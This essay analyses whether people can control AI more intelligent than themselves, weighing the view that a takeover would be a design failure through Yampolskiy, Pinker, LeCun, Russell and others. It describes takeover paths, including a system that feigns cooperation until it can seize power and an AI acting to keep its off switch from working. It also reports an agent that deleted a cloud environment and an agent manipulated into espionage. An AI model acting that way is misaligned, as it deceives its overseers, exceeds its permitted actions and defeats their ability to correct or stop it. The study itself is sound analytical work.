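# Can humans control machines more intelligent than themselves? The argument that an AI takeover would be a design failure

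## What it means to control a machine

Whether people can control machines more intelligent than themselves is an open question in artificial intelligence (AI) research. Some scientists say yes, because people design the machines. On this view, a machine that took power from its makers would be badly designed, and competent engineers would prevent or repair the flaw. Critics reply that nobody has shown this, and that such control must be demonstrated before anyone relies on it. Developers train today's AI systems rather than specifying their behaviour rule by rule, and they cannot fully explain or predict the result.

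The two answers partly agree. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes two AI researchers, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who concede that control may be nearly impossible if the machine is much more intelligent than humans and is trying to escape. They base their hope on what they call humans' one key advantage, that the designers decide the machine's goals. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks this advantage is far from enough and argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

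*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they expect and finds the same disagreement. One group thinks the first builder of a superintelligent machine will dominate the world. Another thinks such a machine will lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The two groups largely agree on how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about whether the machine's operators will have the technical means to control it. A third group expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without upheaval on that scale.

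### Turing and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, expected machines to take control at some stage. He said so in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. In another remark that year, quoted by Wilks in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but added that humans, as a species, would still feel greatly humbled.

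I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one (*Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, 1959). People would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Whether that led to Utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled it. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

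Good (1966), in a paper that other writers date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A writer for Gizmodo observed that people who quote the passage nearly always leave out this condition. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, where Good says that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

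Good's condition is strange because he expects the machine to tell people how to control it. The machine must therefore already be docile when people ask, and they need some way to tell a good answer from a bad one. His 1959 remark places the work of control earlier, when people choose the machine's aim. Scientists who trust in design are closer to his 1959 view.

### Programming and training

In this debate, a superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks. Some writers define it more strictly. Amadori and colleagues report that experts use the word for a machine that surpasses the brightest human minds in every field, and sometimes for one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. They use a separate term, artificial general intelligence, for a system that can automate most of the tasks people perform.

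There are two ways of building AI, and only one of them looks like design in the ordinary sense. In the older way, a programmer writes rules. A thermostat's software, for example, has a line that turns the heating on below 18 degrees, and if the room is too cold, an engineer can find that line and change it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can interpret the reasoning of rule-based systems more directly, and that the output is reliable as long as the system stays within the field its rules cover.

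The newer way is training. A neural network is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The calculation contains adjustable numbers, the weights, and a large network has many billions of them. They start out random, so the first outputs are gibberish. The developers choose an objective, which is the quantity that training is to improve; for a language model this is at first usually success at predicting the next word of a text. They express it as a loss function L, which turns the network's errors on a batch of examples into a single number. A computer then applies gradient descent, which repeats one small step a great many times:

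w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the full list of weights. The gradient ∇L(w) gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and η sets the size of the step. After enough steps the network answers well, and the final weights determine how it behaves. Nobody chose those weights one by one, and unlike the thermostat, the network has no line of code to look up that sets its behavior.

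Training is still an indirect form of design. People pick the data, the shape of the network and the objective, and they can retrain the system if they dislike the result. Many systems also combine training with explicit rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2, a program for geometry problems, joins a trained language model to a rule-based engine. But Chin and colleagues add that training typically yields systems that are more opaque and less predictable than rule-based ones, and that an AI system can have goals its designers never explicitly gave it. The word "objective" can therefore mean either the quantity in the training code or whatever the finished system pursues, and the two are easy to confuse.

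Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what people want it to pursue. Yampolskiy reproduces a formal definition by a writer named Worley. Let X be a set of options, and let U_H and U_A be functions that score each option for a human H and an AI system A. Then A is aligned with H over X if, for every pair of options x and y, U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y). The machine's scores may differ from the human's, but it never ranks two options the opposite way. Worley recognized that the definition is hard to apply to humanity as a whole, which may have no consistent ranking for a machine to match. A system could also satisfy the formula without anyone being able to tell. Worley eventually required both that the machine learn the human's values and that the human know the machine well enough to believe it shares them.

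AI systems have changed quickly, and remarks from 2019 or 2020 about how little AI can do on its own no longer describe them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company Anthropic released in February 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that METR's present tasks cannot measure reliably beyond that. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figures are little guide to other kinds of work, and they fall well short of showing superintelligence. But they do describe systems that can act for long stretches without a person deciding each step. Chin and colleagues give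 an example of misuse, citing Anthropic's report of November 2025 that a group, allegedly backed by a state, had manipulated the company's programming agent into carrying out a large share of a cyber espionage operation, at a rate of requests that no human team could match.

### Four kinds of control

The sense of control that matters in this dispute is people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop a machine so that what happens stays within what they accept. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related concepts, and they differ in what they require. Some require a machine to behave according to its user's intentions. Another requires only that an AI produce good outcomes when someone runs it. A third concerns whether people can regain control once the normal means of instructing the system have failed. A machine that produced good outcomes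 but could not be switched off would meet the second definition but not the third.

Yampolskiy proposes a four-step scale of control, which he illustrates with a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. The passenger gets exactly what she ordered, but has no protection against her own careless wording. Yampolskiy (2022) put Siri and other narrow assistants in this class. Under implicit control, the car pulls over at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder, and she gives up control over when it stops.

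Under aligned control, the software uses a model of the passenger to infer that she is probably looking for a toilet, and drives on to the first rest stop. She no longer has to find the right words, but she depends on the software guessing correctly. If she wanted to get out because she felt ill or had stopped trusting the car, the guess is wrong and the car keeps moving. Under delegated control, she gives no order. The car takes her to the gym because the software has worked out that exercise would do her good. She may well be better off, but she has given up the choice of where to go. Yampolskiy writes that in this case the AI is in control.

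He also considers merging humans with machines, but expects little from it because the machine part would keep improving while the brain did not. The brain would become a bottleneck and eventually be removed from the loop. He uses the whole scale to argue that people cannot have both control and safety, because they may give foolish or malicious orders if they keep control and are no longer in charge if they hand it over.

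The example leaves out whether the passenger can overrule the car. Suppose it is heading for the rest stop and she says "no, here". She is still in control if it pulls over, even though it guessed wrongly, but not if it drives on, however good its model of her may be. Likewise, if she can turn the car round on the trip to the gym, she has delegated a decision and can take it back. Yampolskiy's four steps therefore measure how much interpretation a person hands over, not whether the person can correct the machine, which could remain possible at any step. That ability is hardest to keep at the last step, where the person has stopped giving orders and may not notice that an order would no longer work.

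### Who is in control, and at what level

Yampolskiy's example of the passenger concerns one machine, but Chin and colleagues define control in general, in terms of goals. Someone is in control if they can choose goals that are achievable but would not happen anyway, and can then be relied on to achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun would rise anyway. Someone who sets out to win the lottery without cheating is not in control either, even if they win, because they could not be relied on to do so.

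In this argument, an entity is whatever sets the goals, and a system is whatever the entity uses to reach them. A person, a company or a leaderless research community can be an entity. An AI system can be one too if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, and the argument leaves aside whether it is conscious. A thermostat is only a system, because someone else sets its target temperature.

An entity in control needs four things, which Chin and colleagues illustrate with the running example of a delivery company. The company must be able to set goals and reset them, for instance when bad weather closes a road. It needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. It also needs enough capacity to cope with the conditions it meets. Chin and colleagues, following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, call this requisite variety, and they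 count only the capacity that the system will actually use. A boiler's capacity to heat a building through a blizzard does not count if its settings never let it run at full power. Finally, the goals of the company's parts must fit its own. If a driver takes the lorry across the state line and steals the parcels, the company has lost control of that delivery, even though the driver is in control and both driver and lorry are working perfectly well.

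The last two requirements conflict. A driver with more freedom can deal with more surprises, but he also has more chances to do something the company would hate, and rules that prevent this also stop him from improvising. The conflict is probably worse with a machine more capable than its owners, because they want it to find solutions they could not have found, and every restriction they add eliminates some of those.

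Lower-level goals serve higher-level ones, and people can lose control at one level but keep it at a higher one. A lorry driver who skids on a wet road can regain control and still reach his destination, but if the skid ends in a fatal crash, he fails at every higher goal too. Chin and colleagues apply this idea to the Titanic. If the iceberg had ruptured four watertight compartments, the crew would have lost those compartments but probably still sailed to New York. It ruptured five, and they lost the ship. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York, though late, and the company would have met its higher goal despite losing the ship. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without steering each sheep. A claim that someone has lost control is therefore incomplete without saying who lost it and at what level.

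This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every misbehaving chatbot as a sign that humanity is losing control, because most such failures stay at the bottom level. But the higher levels need preparation, as the Titanic's passengers needed lifeboats on board before the collision, and a failure stays local only if whatever failed cannot reach the levels above. A flooded compartment cannot interfere with an evacuation, but a machine that could plan and act at several levels at once might be able to. Chin and colleagues grant that most discussion of the subject concerns hypothetical systems able to undermine human oversight completely, and that no amount of control over human institutions would be enough against those. Their own concern is with everything short of that. Their definition of losing control is correspondingly broad (it includes a person missing a train), which suits the study of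 companies and governments better than the question of whether people could stop a particular machine.

### Control and prediction

Critics of the design view often point out, probably correctly, that nobody can foresee what a more intelligent machine will do, but this alone doesn't show that humans can't control one.

Someone who owns a chess engine that plays better than she does can still switch it off whenever she likes. She cannot foresee its moves, because if she could, she could play them herself and would be as strong as the engine. But she can foresee more general things, for example that the moves will be legal and that she will probably lose. None of this requires the engine to have a mind. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite chess programs as examples of goal-directed machines in arguing that a machine can reshape the world to suit its preferences without being conscious.

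The sunrise is the opposite case, because people can predict it very well but cannot control it. Prediction and control are still connected. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that whoever regulates something well must have a good model of it. The chess engine's owner has a very crude model (cut the power and the engine stops), which is enough because it is correct.

The owner's crude model of the engine is correct because the engine can act only on the board, which makes the example favorable to optimists. Its objective ranks positions and its only outputs are moves, so its calculation includes neither the computer nor the owner, and no move could keep the power on. A system that writes and runs software, or sends messages to people, acts in the same world as its own off switch. Some of the moves its owner cannot foresee might then affect the switch, in which case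 her model would fail at the one point where she relies on it. The engine example refutes the quick argument that people can never control what they cannot predict, but anyone who wants to extend it to a superintelligence has to explain why the switch would go on working.

### Loss of control and takeover

People lose control of a system when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it in ways that matter to them. An AI takeover is a loss of control on the scale of a whole society, with AI systems holding the decisive power. People can lose control without a takeover, and ordinary software is enough to cause it. Chin and colleagues report that in December 2025 Kiro, an AI agent, deleted and rewrote an entire environment at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing business, causing a regional outage of over 13 hours. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms that involved no AI fell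 into a feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. In both cases people lost control without any machine gaining it. Charlotte Stix and co-authors, whom Chin and colleagues cite, propose grading such events by severity and persistence. The outage and the crash were costly but short. A takeover would be extreme on both measures, which is a reason to be cautious about treating small incidents as evidence about large ones.

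A takeover also need not be a catastrophe, though people might not be content with it. Yampolskiy, who is very pessimistic about control, writes that losing control to AI does not necessarily threaten humanity's existence; it means that people are not in charge and a superintelligence decides everything.

An AI takeover need not be sudden. The paths that Amadori and colleagues describe range from a single system that behaves cooperatively until it is strong enough and then seizes power, to people gradually ceding control as AI systems replace them in the economy, politics and the rest of social life. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, separates three ways people could end up powerless: AI systems might actively exercise power over them, undermine their ability to get what they want, or come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Only the first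 looks much like the takeover of popular fiction. The gradual path is harder to reconcile with the view that a takeover requires a design flaw, since every machine along the way might do exactly what its buyers had asked of it.

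## The argument that a takeover would be a design failure

The belief that a takeover requires a design flaw is one step in a longer argument:

1. A machine's aims and powers come from its design.
2. A takeover would therefore need a flaw in that design.
3. Engineers can foresee such flaws, find them by testing or engineer them out.
4. The people in charge will do this before the damage is irreversible.

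The conclusion is that a takeover is unlikely, and that people can assume they will stay in control unless someone gives a specific reason to doubt it.

The scientists who hold this view do not number their premises, and they stress different ones, but the conclusion needs all four. Premise 3 concerns what engineers can do, while premise 4 concerns what companies and governments will do, given the deadlines and rivals they have at the time. Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the fourth could still expect a takeover.

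Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "flaw" means. If a flaw is a departure from what the makers wanted, the premise looks false, because a gradual takeover would not need one. A defender could broaden the definition to include any design whose use ends badly. That would make premise 2 true by definition, but premise 3 would become much harder to believe, because no test of a single machine would reveal a flaw that arises only when a million firms buy it.

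### Pinker on disaster stories

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), attacks stories in which a machine follows an instruction literally. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI told to make paper clips turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips. In a third, an AI told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

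Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they assume designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine, yet idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that the machine is clever enough to rewire brains but so dim that it misunderstands a simple request. In his view, intelligence consists of choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means from the context, so these abilities are not extras that engineers might forget to install.

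His point about the dim machine works well against the literal-minded genie. A machine that could not tell what people meant by "keep the water level steady" would be a poor product, and its buyers would probably notice early. But a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too. Pinker himself relies on this distinction elsewhere in the essay, where he argues that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, because being smart is not the same as wanting something. By the same reasoning, a clever machine need not want what its makers meant, even if it understands them perfectly, so he can't assume that its intelligence would make it obedient.

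Pinker's point about the designers treats the ability to build a powerful machine and the ability to test it properly as the same talent. Proper testing takes time and someone with the authority to delay the launch, which a company with plenty of technical skill, computing power and data may lack. Pinker answers that advanced societies became obsessed with safety over the twentieth century, and that deaths from accidents fell steeply. He expects AI to develop like other technologies, in small steps, with tests before release and constant adjustment afterwards.

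He also doubts that a machine with bad aims could do much on its own. Without human cooperation it would be "an impotent brain in a vat", since someone would have to build its processors, supply its power and connect it to robots. This protects people only while they keep the machine isolated, and a company that sells AI has good commercial reasons to connect it to as much as possible. Pinker's advice on malevolent, tamperproof computers that are always on is "Don't build one." That is good advice, but premise 4 is about whether people will follow it.

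### LeCun on turbojets and brakes

Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2018 Turing Award, told the Canadian news site The Hub in June 2023 that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He said that demanding safe human-level AI now is like demanding safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had worked out the design. In his view, people would have to build such a machine explicitly, and it would not simply emerge one day. They would begin with versions much less intelligent than humans and run them in a sandbox (a closed-off part of a computer), where they could turn the program off.

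LeCun made much the same argument in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year. He compared the takeover scenario to a plan, in 1960, to build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people aboard and hope that it didn't blow up. Fast Company Middle East quotes him comparing today's language models to a car that does three miles an hour and crashes often. A faster car is scarier, he said, but it has brakes, seatbelts and airbags. He sees little conflict between making AI more capable and making it safe, because nobody can use a fast car without brakes, and a company that wants to sell one has to work on both.

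LeCun is less confident about premise 3 than these comparisons suggest. He told TIME that researchers had not even begun to solve the problem, because they had no good design for a superintelligent system, though he had proposed one with built-in guardrails. He told The Hub that today's language models are "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. So his confidence was in a kind of machine that nobody had built. He thinks that developers will never reach human-level intelligence just by enlarging language models. If he is wrong about that, his argument gives no assurance that the resulting systems would be safe.

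He also expects some designs to fail. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as writing that slight mistakes may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but will not wipe out humanity. In an interview with the journalist Billy Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, he added that if an AI behaves badly, whether "by bad design or deliberately", smarter and better-behaved AIs will take it down, much as police deal with criminals. This fallback works only if the good machines are stronger than the bad one and stay under control themselves, so it assumes that people can control very capable machines, which is the point in dispute.

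On premise 4, LeCun told The Hub that if people cannot build such a machine safely, they will not build it. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and then dropped as too dangerous. He also thinks that nobody will want dangerous machines, so only people with bad intentions have a reason to build them. The nuclear car favors his argument because its danger was obvious before anyone had any to sell.

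Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who was to debate LeCun that evening, told The Hub that people had for years advised developers not to connect powerful AI systems to the internet, teach them to write code or teach them to manipulate humans. Companies had since done all three, he said, under commercial pressure. LeCun could fairly reply that none of this had led to a takeover, and that the systems were not powerful enough to count. Still, the companies dropped these precautions before anyone had shown that they were unnecessary, whereas premise 4 requires people to keep precautions until that has been shown.

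### Bryson on artefacts and responsibility

Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, is more interested in who is responsible for a machine. In a 2023 conversation, published by Carnegie Council as *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), she says that AI products, like nuclear power stations but unlike the climate, exist only because people engineered them. She sees this as a reason to learn from nuclear regulation, though she grants that the two technologies differ in many ways.

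Bryson thinks it makes no sense to hold an AI system responsible for anything. Societies hold people responsible through penalties, which work because humans hate losing money, being shamed and being isolated. Solitary confinement, for example, is so painful that it counts as torture. A robot could produce the sentence "I don't like to be alone", but she does not believe that anyone will build into it the aversion to isolation that makes prison a punishment. People can build and use a machine responsibly or irresponsibly, so the responsibility is theirs. She would like "alignment" to mean that a system does some combination of what its developers and its users want, and she notes that companies increasingly decide what users may do with their systems.

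This is a strong statement of premise 1, and it has a practical use, because a company that could treat its product as an independent agent could blame it for any harm it did. Bryson thinks keeping control is feasible but takes regulators as well as engineers. She sees hope of "harnessing this whole thing" as long as there are strong democracies, or at least enough people who care about human wellbeing, with enough wealth to get the companies' attention. Most of her examples of firms behaving better are firms that the law had obliged to do so.

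### Blame, possibility and prediction

Someone who calls a takeover a design failure could mean that the makers would be responsible, or that a better design was possible. They could also be predicting that people will use the better design, which is the only one of these claims that makes a takeover unlikely.

Suppose a road bridge collapses under a line of lorries, and an inquiry finds that the bolts were too thin for the load. The firm that built the bridge is to blame. To show that a better design was possible, the inquiry also has to establish that thicker bolts were available and would have held, which is probably easy. But blaming the firm doesn't settle whether the next bridge will have thicker bolts. That depends on whether the next firm reads the report, whether its client will pay for the bolts, and whether an inspector has the power to close the site.

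The verdict is, if anything, slight evidence against the prediction. People usually blame a builder because the builder could have done better, so whenever they rightly call a design failure avoidable, somebody had a better option and didn't take it.

A firm can be to blame for a failed bridge even if no better design existed. Suppose the gorge was too wide for any material the firm could buy. The firm would be to blame for building the bridge at all, though no choice of bolts would have saved it. The safe course was to leave the gorge alone, as Pinker and LeCun recommend for a machine that nobody can make safe. That takes more restraint than buying thicker bolts, particularly if a rival firm has already started building a bridge of its own.

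Bryson's argument is mainly about blame, while Pinker and LeCun move more freely between the three. When they call a careless design idiotic or stupid, they are judging the people who would build it, but they also mean to reassure their listeners that nobody will. It isn't rare for people to do stupid things with technology that makes money, so the judgement gives little reassurance.

### The Pinker–Russell debate on objectives

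Pinker defended his view in June 2020 against Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The transcript, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), shows that they agreed on a good deal. Russell did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected that people would probably get early warnings, and would then either learn to make the technology safe or restrict it severely. They disagreed about how much work it would take to make that forecast come true.

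Pinker first objected to the idea of a machine with a single goal, saying that even stupid artefacts are not designed that way. Car designers do not aim only for speed, but also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He thought that giving an untested machine one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure would be so plainly moronic that engineers needed no warning against it. Russell had once remarked that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because people just call that building bridges. Pinker quoted this against him, saying that AI that avoids such idiocies is likewise just AI.

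Russell replied that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish". By that definition an intelligent machine can't be a problem, but the definition doesn't help anyone build one. Researchers had a method that Russell called the standard model, in which they build a powerful optimiser, a program that searches for whatever scores highest on its objective, and then give it an objective. He said that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had meant the paper-clip story as a thought experiment about wrong objectives, not as a likely way for humanity to end.

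Pinker denied attacking straw men, since he had taken one of his examples, a machine that gives people tumours to find a cure for cancer, from Russell's own book. He said a lot of money was going into AI, but not into super-optimisers with the power to kidnap people. He agreed that a super-optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, but thought it would also be self-evidently unintelligent.

Russell's central move was to say that the number of goals makes no difference. A machine with a thousand goals still has to choose between futures that serve some goals better and others worse, so it needs a way to trade them off. One simple way is a weighted sum:

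U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here x is a possible future, each u is a score for how well one goal does in that future, and each w is the weight of that goal. The sum gives every future a single number, so the machine can rank them all. It can also account for strict rules by ranking every future that breaks a rule below every future that does not. The car's designers also traded one goal against another when they gave up a little power for a quieter exhaust.

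The outcome therefore depends on whether the machine ranks possible futures as humans do, and Russell thought that it inevitably would not. Someone who lists a thousand things that people care about will probably miss a million more. For example, nobody would list the colour of the sky, because nobody is debating whether to change it, but a lot of people would be very upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

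Russell said that, under fairly general algebraic conditions, an optimiser will push the items missing from its objective to extreme values, because doing so improves its score on the items that are included. Suppose a town has 100 units of money to divide between schools, x, and parks, y, and values the result at √x + √y, so that each extra unit spent on either adds a little less than the one before. The best division is 50 units each, which gives a value of about 14.1. A machine whose objective includes only schools will spend all 100 units on them, because spending anything on parks would lower its score, and the town will end up with a value of 10.

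The harm an omission does depends on how people's values combine. If the town cares about 100 things in this way and the objective leaves out one of them, the value falls from 100 to about 99.5. Hardly anyone would notice, so giving the machine many goals has made it a good deal safer. But some things have no substitute. If the missing item is breathable air, the value is more like a product, x × y, in which a zero anywhere makes the total zero. An objective with 99 correct entries out of 100 could then lead to a worthless future. Pinker would say, reasonably, that nobody will forget air. Russell worries that a superintelligent machine will find actions that are inconceivable by human standards, so its designers may not realise that they need to mention air.

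Pinker still rejected the scare stories, because all of them involve a single goal. He asked whether AI researchers needed a warning against the absurd project of maximising human happiness. No system has zero risk of every conceivable failure, he said, and some of those risks are infinitesimal. He argued that worrying about them also does harm, as when fear kept countries from using nuclear power against climate change. The same reasoning, he said, could justify spending money to prevent the evolution of killer gerbils. Russell answered that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding killer gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether that was a good idea. He said he had used the happiness example to show that the obvious fix fails, and he invited Pinker to write out the right objective in his next paper if he thought it was easy to specify.

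### The same debate on testing

Both men wanted tests. Pinker said that engineers ought to "test the living daylights" out of any system before they give it control over anything. Russell thought it optimistic to rely on this for a machine more powerful than the human race, since people cannot fully test even ordinary products. His example was Intel's Pentium chip. The company tested it with billions of multiplications, he said, and still missed a bug that made some results wrong. (The famous Pentium bug, from 1994, was actually in division, but this makes no difference to his argument.)

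Billions of tests could miss the Pentium bug because two 64-bit numbers can form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different pairs. A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to get through them all, so tests can easily miss a rare fault. Formal verification is a stronger method that uses mathematical proof to cover every input at once, and Russell said that it would have caught the bug. But it normally proves only that a program's outputs match a specification. For a superintelligent machine, people would want to know that the machine and the world together will develop in a way they like, and Russell said that control theorists can prove such things only for a few very simple systems.

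Pinker also argued that the complexities that make it hard to foresee every failure make it hard to build a superintelligence. Human reactions are chaotic and unpredictable for the machine as well as for its testers. No one can program complete knowledge of the physical universe into a machine, so it would have to learn by experiment, no faster than the physical world allows. He expected a real machine to make mistakes and do stupid things, unlike the machines in disaster stories, which flawlessly outsmart people, improve themselves and defeat every attempt at control.

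This is a good reply to any story in which the machine never errs. A machine that had to experiment before it could deceive people, for instance, would sometimes get caught, and its makers would learn from that. The reply is weaker against a machine that is much better than people at most things but still makes mistakes. Such a machine could do serious harm without predicting everything, and its mistakes might be harmful too. The symmetry is also imperfect, because a builder succeeds if the machine does well most of the time, while a tester who wants to rule out disaster has to find the rare failures, as with the Pentium, a very good chip that occasionally gave wrong answers.

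Russell agreed that the idea of a machine predicting the next hundred years in detail was nonsense, but he denied that systems with global consequences were impossible. He borrowed an example from the inventor Danny Hillis, in which the fossil fuel industry is seen as an AI system that maximises something like a stream of quarterly profits, ignores many other human concerns, and has outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. His explanation has the advantage of needing no superintelligent entity. But it also describes important damage that was left out of the calculation, so it fits Russell's account of omitted variables.

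Near the end, Russell recounted an exchange with LeCun on Facebook. LeCun had said that there was no real risk, because only extremely stupid people would give a powerful system the wrong objective and release it worldwide. Russell offered the example of optimising click-through, which means choosing what to show people according to how likely they are to click on it. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped using click-through years ago and, when Russell asked why, replied, "Oh, because it was the incorrect objective."

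The story comes from Russell alone, but if it is accurate, Facebook, a company full of competent engineers, did what LeCun thought only extremely stupid people would do. It later replaced the objective, much as LeCun's idea of gradual refinement would predict. The episode therefore supports the idea that engineers can correct a design flaw but counts against the idea that they reliably do so before deployment. Facebook could correct the flaw after deployment because its system did nothing to stop the engineers from changing it.

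Pinker concluded by repeating his support for ordinary safety work and his objection to the word "existential". He feared that clever people were using their limited capacity for worry on exotic hypotheticals and neglecting climate change. He recalled that people in the 1970s had worried about running out of petroleum, whereas the problem now was having too much of it.

### Later statements by Pinker and LeCun

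In March 2023, Pinker was still scornful of the idea that AI is an existential threat. His statement in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) describes discussions of the threat as cut off from biology, psychology, the history of technology and real AI. He complained that people start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. Long chains are fragile, but the design-failure argument is a chain too. If each of its four premises had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The remaining 34 per cent would be the probability that people had presumed control because of an argument with a false premise. It would not be the probability of a takeover, which might fail to happen for other reasons.

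By September 2026 Pinker had changed his mind on two points. He explained his position in an open letter to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 20 per cent and had challenged him to a public debate. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report that relays The Decoder's account of the letter, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. He still considers the risk of extinction exaggerated, but he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering based on independent oversight, accountability and human control.

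His admission about recklessness matters more here than his admission about capability. In 2019 he called the disaster stories self-refuting partly because they required brilliant designers to behave like idiots. He now says that companies able to build remarkable machines released them with a recklessness he had not foreseen. That is far less reckless than giving an untested machine control of the planet, so his old argument still holds against the most extreme stories. But he can no longer assume that talented developers will be prudent, and his demand for independent oversight suggests that he doesn't.

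The admission about capability weakens Pinker's claim that superintelligence would be very hard to build. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that each time newer models had overcome the failures he pointed to. For example, GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two, but GPT-4 could. To counter Pinker's view that intelligence is a collection of separate tools, Alexander cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. This is decent evidence that AI systems tend to improve at all kinds of tasks. It does not address Pinker's other point, that a machine can gain some kinds of knowledge only by observing the world and experimenting on it, which takes time however clever the machine is.

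LeCun's views have hardly changed. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a talk that was online by October 2025, reports that he expected human-level AI within five to ten years, probably from designs other than language models. He still believed that guardrails would make such systems safe by construction, and still compared the task to aircraft safety. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech conference in 2026 he accused the big laboratories of hypnotising themselves with language models. He also dismissed doomsday scenarios about security, remarking that email had brought spam and scams, and people had fixed those too.

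Email is an odd example to use in defence of premise 4, because people dealt with spam after it had become a nuisance. They could wait because a full inbox does no lasting damage and does not stop people from filtering it. LeCun's complaint about the laboratories is also awkward for his position. In 2023 he predicted that developers would abandon language models, which he called intrinsically unsafe, for something more controllable. Three years later he was criticising the whole industry for building little besides language models. He doesn't think language models will ever be intelligent enough for this to matter much, but the companies have not switched to the kind of design he considers safe.

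The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) applies the design-failure view to that year's accidents. It argues that the incidents with "rogue" AI came less from mysterious new capabilities than from oversight and engineering flaws, which known security practices such as standard sandbox controls and continuous monitoring can mitigate. If this is right, it supports premise 3, since engineers already know what to do. It gives less support to premise 4, because these practices were standard before the incidents and the developers had either not applied them or not applied them well enough. The editorial welcomes the voluntary precautions that AI executives had just agreed to at the White House, but calls them only a start. It urges Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and to clarify who is liable when an AI system harms outsiders.

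## Whether a machine has only the motives its designers give it

The first premise of the design-failure argument is that a machine's aims and powers come from its design. People disagree about whether a machine can end up with aims that its designers neither chose nor noticed. Pinker and LeCun think a machine would seek power only if somebody built that ambition into it, and a respectable philosophical argument supports their view.

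### Intelligence and motivation

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. In the debate with Russell published by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker explained that Hume meant reasoning can work out how to get something but cannot settle what to want, not that people should follow their impulses. Pinker made the same point about John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. The theory requires a person's choices to be consistent, and someone who cares about other people's happiness can be as consistent as an egoist.

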